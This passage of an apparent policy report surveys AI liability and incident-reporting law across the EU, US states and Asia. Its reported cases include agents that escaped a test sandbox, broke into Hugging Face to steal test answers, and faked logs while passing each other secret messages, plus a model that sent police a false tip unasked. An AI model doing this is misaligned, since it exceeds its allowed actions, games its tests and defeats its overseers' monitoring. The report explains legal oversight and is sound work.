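| Progress by late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
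| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft out for consultation that month, but Januschewsky found that no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

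If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the patient usually can't rely on the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments. But judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The patient might also be able to sue the government for missing the deadline, though that would be a second difficult case.

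These delays allow a small test of whether countries that use AI heavily are late to adopt safeguards. Of the ten EU members in the earlier comparison, Ireland, France and Spain have the most AI users, and none of the three had published a draft. All of the other seven except Austria had published at least a draft. If AI use and progress on the directive were unrelated, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that the top three all lacked a draft. But this result is easy to overrate, because Sweden and Denmark also have many AI users and both had drafts. The directive also covers products without AI, such as toasters, so a delay may have nothing to do with a government's attitude to AI.

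The directive aims to make the law the same across the EU, but some differences will remain. Finland will continue to deny companies the development risk defence. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may benefit more easily from the presumptions. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, since on most points it permits neither stricter nor weaker national rules. Denmark wants to keep a rule under which a distributor must show that it didn't make a defective product dangerous, which would give injured people there another company to sue.

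For AI, the differences over proof probably matter most. Until the Court of Justice settles the question, two patients with the same injury from the same chatbot could get different results from courts in Stockholm and Berlin. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, which will be the first good evidence of how often people win AI cases. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030.

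### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the Product Liability Directive. It would have made negligence claims under national law, including those against deployers, easier to prove in two ways, without introducing strict liability or new kinds of compensation.

Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed that a company had broken its duty of care if it refused. Courts would also have presumed that a company's mistake led to the AI's output if the claimant showed that the company broke a duty meant to prevent such harm, that the mistake was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. For AI outside the high-risk category, this second presumption would have applied only if the court thought the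 link between the mistake and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

Under the proposal, if a company's AI system automatically rejected a job applicant and the developer had ignored its duty to check the training data for bias, the applicant wouldn't have had to trace how that data affected the decision. The proposal might have helped the diabetic patient less, because it excluded cases in which a person caused the harm after merely taking an AI system's advice into account, and the clinic could say that its receptionist made the decision.

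The European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the proposal, arguing that consumers shouldn't have to prove fault at all. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee, called it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member responsible for the proposal in Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies.

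The Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability rules as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. This looks like governments loosening rules to attract investment, but the proposal had been stuck for more than two years and might have failed anyway.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its maker liable. Her comparison fits the cases the Product Liability Directive already covers better than those it leaves out. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and it gives an injured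 person no right to compensation.

### The harms that remain outside

Without the second directive, people with other kinds of harm have to rely on older laws that weren't written for AI.

| Harm | Covered by the Product Liability Directive? | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| A patient becomes seriously ill after wrong advice | Yes | Malpractice claim against the clinic |
| A hiring system rejects someone because of their ethnicity | No | Equality law |
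| An AI agent loses a customer's savings | No | Contract or negligence |
| A chatbot reveals someone's health records | No, if that is the only harm | Data protection law |
| A faulty AI system interrupts a company's business | No | Contract or negligence |

The gap is smaller than it looks for discrimination claims, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts can be hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to give any information could count against it. An applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is in a worse position.

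The larger gap in liability is pure financial loss, particularly as people let AI agents spend and invest for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses someone's money. JPMorgan makes the client bear its agent's losses. A bank may be willing to cover some losses to win customers, but otherwise the customer has to argue that the terms were unfair or that the bank was careless.

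### Four ways to divide responsibility

When several companies contribute to an injury, one way to divide the cost is to make whoever could have changed the product pay. The Product Liability Directive does this by keeping manufacturers liable for their updates. But several parties often share control over an AI product. For example, an American developer may control the model, a software firm may control the instructions it adds, and a clinic may decide whether a nurse checks the result.

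Another approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose any one of three precautions would prevent the same injuries. Each clinic could have a nurse check the chatbot's advice for €20,000 a year. The software firm could test its chatbot on more emergencies for €500,000 a year, or the developer could improve the model's medical answers for €5 million a year.

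| Number of clinics and software firms | Nurses check | Software firms test | Developer improves the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinics, 1 firm | €0.2 million | €0.5 million | €5 million |
| 1,000 clinics, 1 firm | €20 million | €0.5 million | €5 million |
| 1,000 clinics, 50 firms | €20 million | €25 million | €5 million |

When the product has few users, checks by the clinics are cheapest. As it spreads, testing by the software firm becomes cheaper, and once many firms build on the same model, the developer should act. The numbers are invented, but in general a developer can fix a fault once for everybody, so wide deployment strengthens the case for making developers pay. Courts would find this approach hard to apply, since they rarely know what each precaution costs or how well it works.

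Joint liability lets the injured person collect full damages from one company and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. If the American developer pays all of the patient's €300,000 in damages, it might recover €200,000 from a software firm that was mostly responsible. If that firm is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the patient. This protects victims well, but it gives rich suppliers a reason to avoid risky customers, as DuPont did after Vitek's jaw implants failed.

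Companies can also divide the cost by contract, which works reasonably well between large businesses that can negotiate. A small software firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, including any cap on what it can recover. The directive doesn't prevent such caps between companies.

EU lawmakers included some help for small software firms. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover the cost of a defect from that firm. This protection is designed for a small supplier with a larger customer. In the AI market, a small firm often builds on a large company's model instead, so the rule does not help the chatbot firm.

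The best arrangement for injured people is probably to hold the companies jointly liable, then have the companies divide the cost according to who had control or who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The directive comes close to this, but it leaves the division of the cost to national law and contracts.

### A downloadable model that someone else has altered

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download. A start-up trains it further on medical conversations and sells the result as a triage chatbot, but the extra training makes it worse at recognising emergencies.

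The start-up is liable as the manufacturer of the chatbot. A business that modifies someone else's product can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. The start-up would find this very hard to prove, because further training can change numbers throughout a model, whereas with most software an engineer can point to the lines that changed.

The original developer has better defences. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and even a commercial developer can defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release. It also seems to have lost control of copies that others have downloaded, because it can't update them.

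It isn't clear how many developers can use the open-source exemption. Some open-weight licences restrict what people may do with the model, which doesn't fit the directive's description of open-source software. A company may also give a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably falls outside the exemption because the business context matters more than the price.

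The start-up would be liable here whether liability falls on whoever controls the system or on whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since it caused the fault and could have tested for it. The two principles give different answers if thousands of anonymous people remove a model's safeguards and some use it for cyberattacks. Those people control the model, but nobody can sue them all, and the developer was the last company able to prevent the harm. Making the developer pay might persuade it to test for such misuse before release, or to stop publishing open models, which would also deprive researchers of them. A licence that forbids cyberattacks does little, because criminals will ignore it and their victims never agreed to it.

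If a hobbyist alters the model and gives it away, the directive does not cover the hobbyist or, in most cases, the original developer. A clinic that downloads the altered model and turns it into its own triage tool would probably count as the manufacturer. The patient could then sue the clinic, which may not realise it has taken on that risk.

### An AI agent that acts unasked

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described a series of such incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*.

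The Philadelphia case arose outside the EU, but it is a useful test of EU law. The developer couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody asked for the tip, since a manufacturer is liable for unexpected behaviour. A claim could still fail because of the type of harm. If officers had wasted a week on the tip, the police would have suffered only a financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover on its own, and a police department can't claim under it anyway. If they had arrested an innocent man, he could have claimed for a medically recognised psychological illness, but not for the lost time or the damage to his reputation alone.

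Another problem is that the directive applies only once a product is on the market or in commercial use, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model still in testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate about harm that agents cause during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development for this reason. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

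Outside the directive, the arrested man would need to identify a human mistake, such as letting the model submit forms on live websites or failing to monitor it. The AI Liability Directive could have helped him link that mistake to the false tip, but only if he first showed that the company had breached a duty of care. Courts have had little chance to decide what that duty requires of someone running an AI agent.

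Dividing responsibility is easy when a developer runs its own model, because one company made every choice. It is harder when a journalist asks a commercial agent to research an old murder and the agent contacts the police. The journalist chose the task and perhaps gave the agent permission to fill in forms. The developer could require confirmation before an agent sends anything to the authorities, and would have to build that check only once. Because the developer could prevent the harm more easily, there is reason to hold it mainly responsible, unless the journalist had switched the check off. If the police then arrested a man, the developer's terms wouldn't bind him, though they might put the whole loss on the journalist. Joint liability would help him most, because he could sue the developer without first working out whose mistake mattered more.

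## Duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits

Accountability duties can make companies disclose information before anyone is hurt. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU, South Korea and China have rules of their own. These duties are new, and regulators have little record of enforcing them. The three state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that California officials thought the best-known AI accident of 2026 didn't count.

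*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the problem these laws are meant to solve. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad ones, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Companies hold most of the evidence, so the laws make them disclose some of it and let officials check what they say. Lawsuits can't replace these duties because they show what went wrong in only one case, often years later, and nobody can sue over a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory and has harmed no one.

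### What a developer owes California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations an hour, so this takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. A company counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has four main duties:

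1. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.
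3. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
4. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law sets no minimum level of safety, so each company decides what to promise. It covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. The definition would not cover a triage chatbot that gave bad advice to a thousand diabetic patients, one at a time.

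Officials can't easily tell when a company breaks its own framework, so they depend partly on its staff to tell them. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public can't request them. From 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. It may not be very informative because so few companies are covered.

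Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005 percent. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

### How the other laws compare

| Law | Covers | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
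|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
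| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Documentation; above the threshold, model testing, risk reduction and incident reports "without undue delay" | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
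| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring, and products such as medical devices | Risk management, records, human oversight, incident reports | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products | The same, but the lower figure for small firms |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" uses such as health care; generative AI; systems above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Risk management, human oversight and labels; for the largest systems, risk assessment and incident monitoring | January 2026; no fines for at least a year | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
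| China, filing and labelling rules | Chatbots and similar services for the public | Security assessment, registration, visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | August 2023; labels from September 2025 | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for filing breaches; more under cybersecurity law |

New York took most of its definitions from California but set a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, even if it hasn't confirmed it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement naming everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day if they don't. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the incident reports and can add requirements, so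 New York could widen the duty without a new law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from public records law, as in California.

Illinois goes further than both by requiring audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Those auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own protocols, so a company with a weak plan would have passed if it followed that plan.

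The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. Prabhakar and colleagues identify the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so it probably covers the triage chatbot. But clinics in most EU countries already use patient chatbots, and their patients will have relied on them for years before the duties begin.

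South Korea imposes broad duties but very small fines. A company might treat a $20,000 fine as a routine cost, though it may care more about a ministry order to change its product. China has the strictest control before release, but much of its security assessment covers political and other banned content, so passing it is weaker evidence about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

### When a safety plan becomes evidence

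Suppose a developer promises in its published safety plan to get an outside test of any model that is good at hacking. It skips the test for one such model, which then breaks into a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues for negligence, it can use the plan to show that the developer knew about the danger and considered the test a sensible precaution. Without a published plan, the hospital would have to prove both points using internal documents and other companies' practices.

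SB 53 leaves other legal rights intact, so the hospital keeps its ordinary claim. The law also doesn't make compliance with the framework a defence, which matters because a company could follow a poor plan perfectly. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, so the hospital couldn't claim damages just because the developer broke the Act. The hospital could probably still cite the breach in a negligence case. A judge might decide that the company had promised more than reasonable care requires, but jurors would still hear about the promise.

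Companies have a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks, because the frameworks may be cited in court and companies can be fined for breaking them. A lawyer who expects either will prefer "we may use outside experts where appropriate" to "we will test every model". The problem would be smaller if a regulator could set minimum contents for frameworks, which New York's rulemaking power might partly allow.

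### One failure and three sets of deadlines

Suppose a German hospital uses an AI agent built on a large American developer's newest model. The agent gets around its restrictions, breaks into the patient records system and shuts it down. A patient dies because doctors can't look up her allergies. The developer sells the model in California, New York and the EU. It learns of the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027.

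| Deadline | Owed to | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | A warning under the California and New York laws, if people are still in imminent danger |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's new AI office | An incident report |
| Saturday 6 March | EU AI Office | A first report on the cyberattack |
| Thursday 11 March | EU AI Office | A first report on the death, if the earlier one didn't cover it |
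| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | An incident report |

The AI Act sets no deadline for incident reports beyond "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cyberattack and ten for a death, but a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue for longer. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The European code also asks for the chain of events and the cause, with updates until the company has resolved the problem.

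California's SB 53 doesn't limit incidents to the state, so the patient's death in Germany doesn't change the developer's duty to report it. But the law doesn't require the developer to warn other hospitals that use the same agent. They depend on the company choosing to warn them or on an official passing the warning along.

If a nurse restores the records in time and nobody is hurt, the EU report on the cyberattack is probably still due. California and New York may no longer require a report, because three of their four categories of incident require actual harm. A very similar incident happened in July 2026.

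### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and put the agents in a computer environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack.

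Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the break-in against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident in the same way. With no deaths or injuries, only the fourth category could apply. It has three conditions:

- The model deceived its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This was uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
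- The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking and hadn't planned an attack on a real company.
- The event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to meet.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research group METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The episode supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. Officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it was deceptive or dangerous, but these laws require the developer to provide them only if it was. A wider rule requiring developers to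 send a short notice of any unexpected loss of control, and a fuller report if officials ask, would avoid much of this problem and add little burden.

The Office of Emergency Services replies that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because too many minor reports could obscure the serious ones. But an escape followed by an attack on another company is not minor, and OpenAI itself now wants a tougher law, although it had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

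European lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report an incident that it did report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the report was required. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems. According to Euractiv, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

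### Compliance and enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it said the company had released a coding model rated as a high cybersecurity risk without the extra safeguards its framework called for (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. In September the group said OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither accusation is known to have led to a fine. One benefit of publishing the plans was that outsiders could compare OpenAI's promises with what it released.

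Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this. SB 53 has no routine check on compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which may show how much he can find out.

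The outside review of that attack shows why Illinois's audits could matter. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate only for an 18-day period starting in late June. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A legal duty to accept audits could stop the company from setting such limits, if the law gives auditors enough access. Auditors would still have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them.

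New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, before the state's law applies, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke into other companies, but some lawyers dispute that the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The outcome will matter more than the number of requests sent, since a finding that the Act does not cover models in testing would leave a large gap.

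### Whether small firms bear the cost

A common objection is that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff while start-ups can't, so these duties protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2026) raises this "regulatory moat" argument in its coverage of OpenAI's request for a stronger law.

The thresholds in the American laws address most of this concern. A start-up that adapts someone else's model hasn't itself used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so neither the chatbot firm nor its clinic has any duties under California's law. A developer that passes the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue has to provide only a basic report on each model and incident reports. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law partly because disclosure leaves companies free to experiment. Even for large developers,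 the extra work seems modest, since the major ones were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

The objection is stronger for the EU's and South Korea's duties on risky uses, which depend on what a product does and can apply to a firm with ten employees. The EU eases the burden a little by lowering the maximum fine for small firms. If the chatbot firm has a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €150,000 instead of €15 million. It still has to pay for testing and documentation, though a clinic might reasonably expect both from anyone selling medical software.

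Thresholds based on computing power miss efficient models. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024. At the rate used above, that is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 4 percent of California's threshold and 40 percent of the EU's. As training gets more efficient, a model could become as dangerous as today's frontier models without reaching either threshold. California's technology department must review its definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

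### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The Accord could produce audits a year before Illinois requires any, and it includes Nvidia, which is best known for making chips. But it sets no fines for companies that miss a deadline or drop their auditor.

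Two bills would go much further. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December 2026, neither had passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

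### How common binding duties are

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU. It looks for provisions on general-purpose AI that cover assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

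Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, and five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the 20 had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on deployers, online platforms and companies that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Counting provisions has limits, because one strict law can protect people better than many pages of guidance. Still, the national strategies show the same gap between endorsing ethical AI and legislating for it.

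Incident reporting is weak even in a sample that includes frontier developers' home countries. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries in its sample (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Whether countries that only use AI can rely on the EU and California to regulate developers depends on what developers change in response. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On one, a developer can write risk reports for European customers and sell the same model elsewhere with much less disclosure, since paperwork is easy to vary by country. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs too much, so everyone gets the safer one. Both could be true, in which case a clinic in Singapore might benefit from safeguards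 that European law required without its government seeing the evidence that they work.

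## Who pays for AI harm in the United States, Asia, the Gulf and Britain

The United States, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain have no general statute on compensation for injuries caused by AI. Injured people there rely on older laws about carelessness and defective products, which courts have only begun to apply to chatbots. American courts have dozens of chatbot injury cases, but none is known to have reached a verdict. A Chinese court ruled for the developer in a case about false chatbot output. Some older laws would help the diabetic patient more than a new AI law that only regulators can enforce.

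| Country | AI user share, early 2026 | Claim against the triage chatbot's maker | Claim against the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% | Strict liability if the court treats the chatbot as a product, otherwise negligence | Malpractice |
| China | 15.4% (to mid-2025) | Probably negligence | Malpractice, or strict liability for a defective medical device |
| South Korea | 37.1% | Negligence, unless the software is part of a physical product | Malpractice |
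| Japan | Outside the top 25 | Negligence, unless the software is part of a physical product | Malpractice |
| Singapore | 63.4% | Negligence | Malpractice |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | General civil code | Malpractice, after review by a medical committee |
| Britain | 42.2% | Negligence; strict liability is uncertain for software | Malpractice |

The patient normally has the burden of proof in all seven countries, but the countries differ in how sure a court must be. In the earlier example, sending patients home caused two-thirds of their intensive care stays. Courts in Britain, Singapore and the United States ask whether something is more likely than not, so a two-thirds probability should normally be enough for full compensation. Chinese, Japanese and South Korean courts generally require a high probability, and two-thirds may not be high enough.

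### The American chatbot cases

In the United States, state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mainly governs compensation for injury. A claimant can argue that a company was negligent, or that its product was defective because of its design or a failure to warn of a danger. California's rules on design defects are unusually generous to claimants. Since a 1978 case about a construction vehicle, a claimant there who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

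The first important ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued that Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, was designed to manipulate users like him and passed itself off as a real person. The companies she sued asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim.

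In May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. According to the Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. Conway also let Garcia sue Google for allegedly helping to develop the technology.

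Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before a jury heard it, and the court dismissed it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). At the same time, they agreed in principle to settle several other families' claims (Fortune, 2026). The settlements may compensate the families sooner than a trial would have, but they leave other victims with only a preliminary ruling from one trial judge, which doesn't bind other courts.

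Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that OpenAI had technology to block conversations but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

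OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It says the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if both claims are true, the chatbot might still have made things worse in the conversations that mattered. A court would need the full record of the conversations and expert evidence on their effect.

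In February 2026, a judge ordered that *Raine* and 11 similar cases be handled together, and paused them until a single judge took over. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it, according to the order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Joint handling avoids contradictory rulings and repeated requests for the same documents, but it makes the earliest claimants wait for the rest. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by July there were about two dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, and that lawyers expected at least 50. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

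Two courts could still reach contradictory rulings on whether ChatGPT was defective, based on largely the same evidence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with the chatbot. The case over her death is in the California courts, and the case over his is in federal court, where a judge refused to pause it in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

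Some victims never used the chatbot. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's deliberate crime. The diabetic patient has a stronger claim than these victims because nobody committed a crime and the company knew clinics would act on the chatbot's advice.

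In the case closest to his, a 19-year-old student died of an overdose. The student's parents say ChatGPT advised him to take a combination of drugs, and they have sued for strict liability, negligence and practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the unlicensed practice claim succeeds, it could help patients in other cases, since a company that sells triage software would struggle to deny that it gives medical advice.

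### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts have long distinguished products from the ideas they contain. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a book's contents are not a product. It rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on a published mushroom guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Other courts had treated faulty aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, and the appeals court suggested that software might also count as a product.

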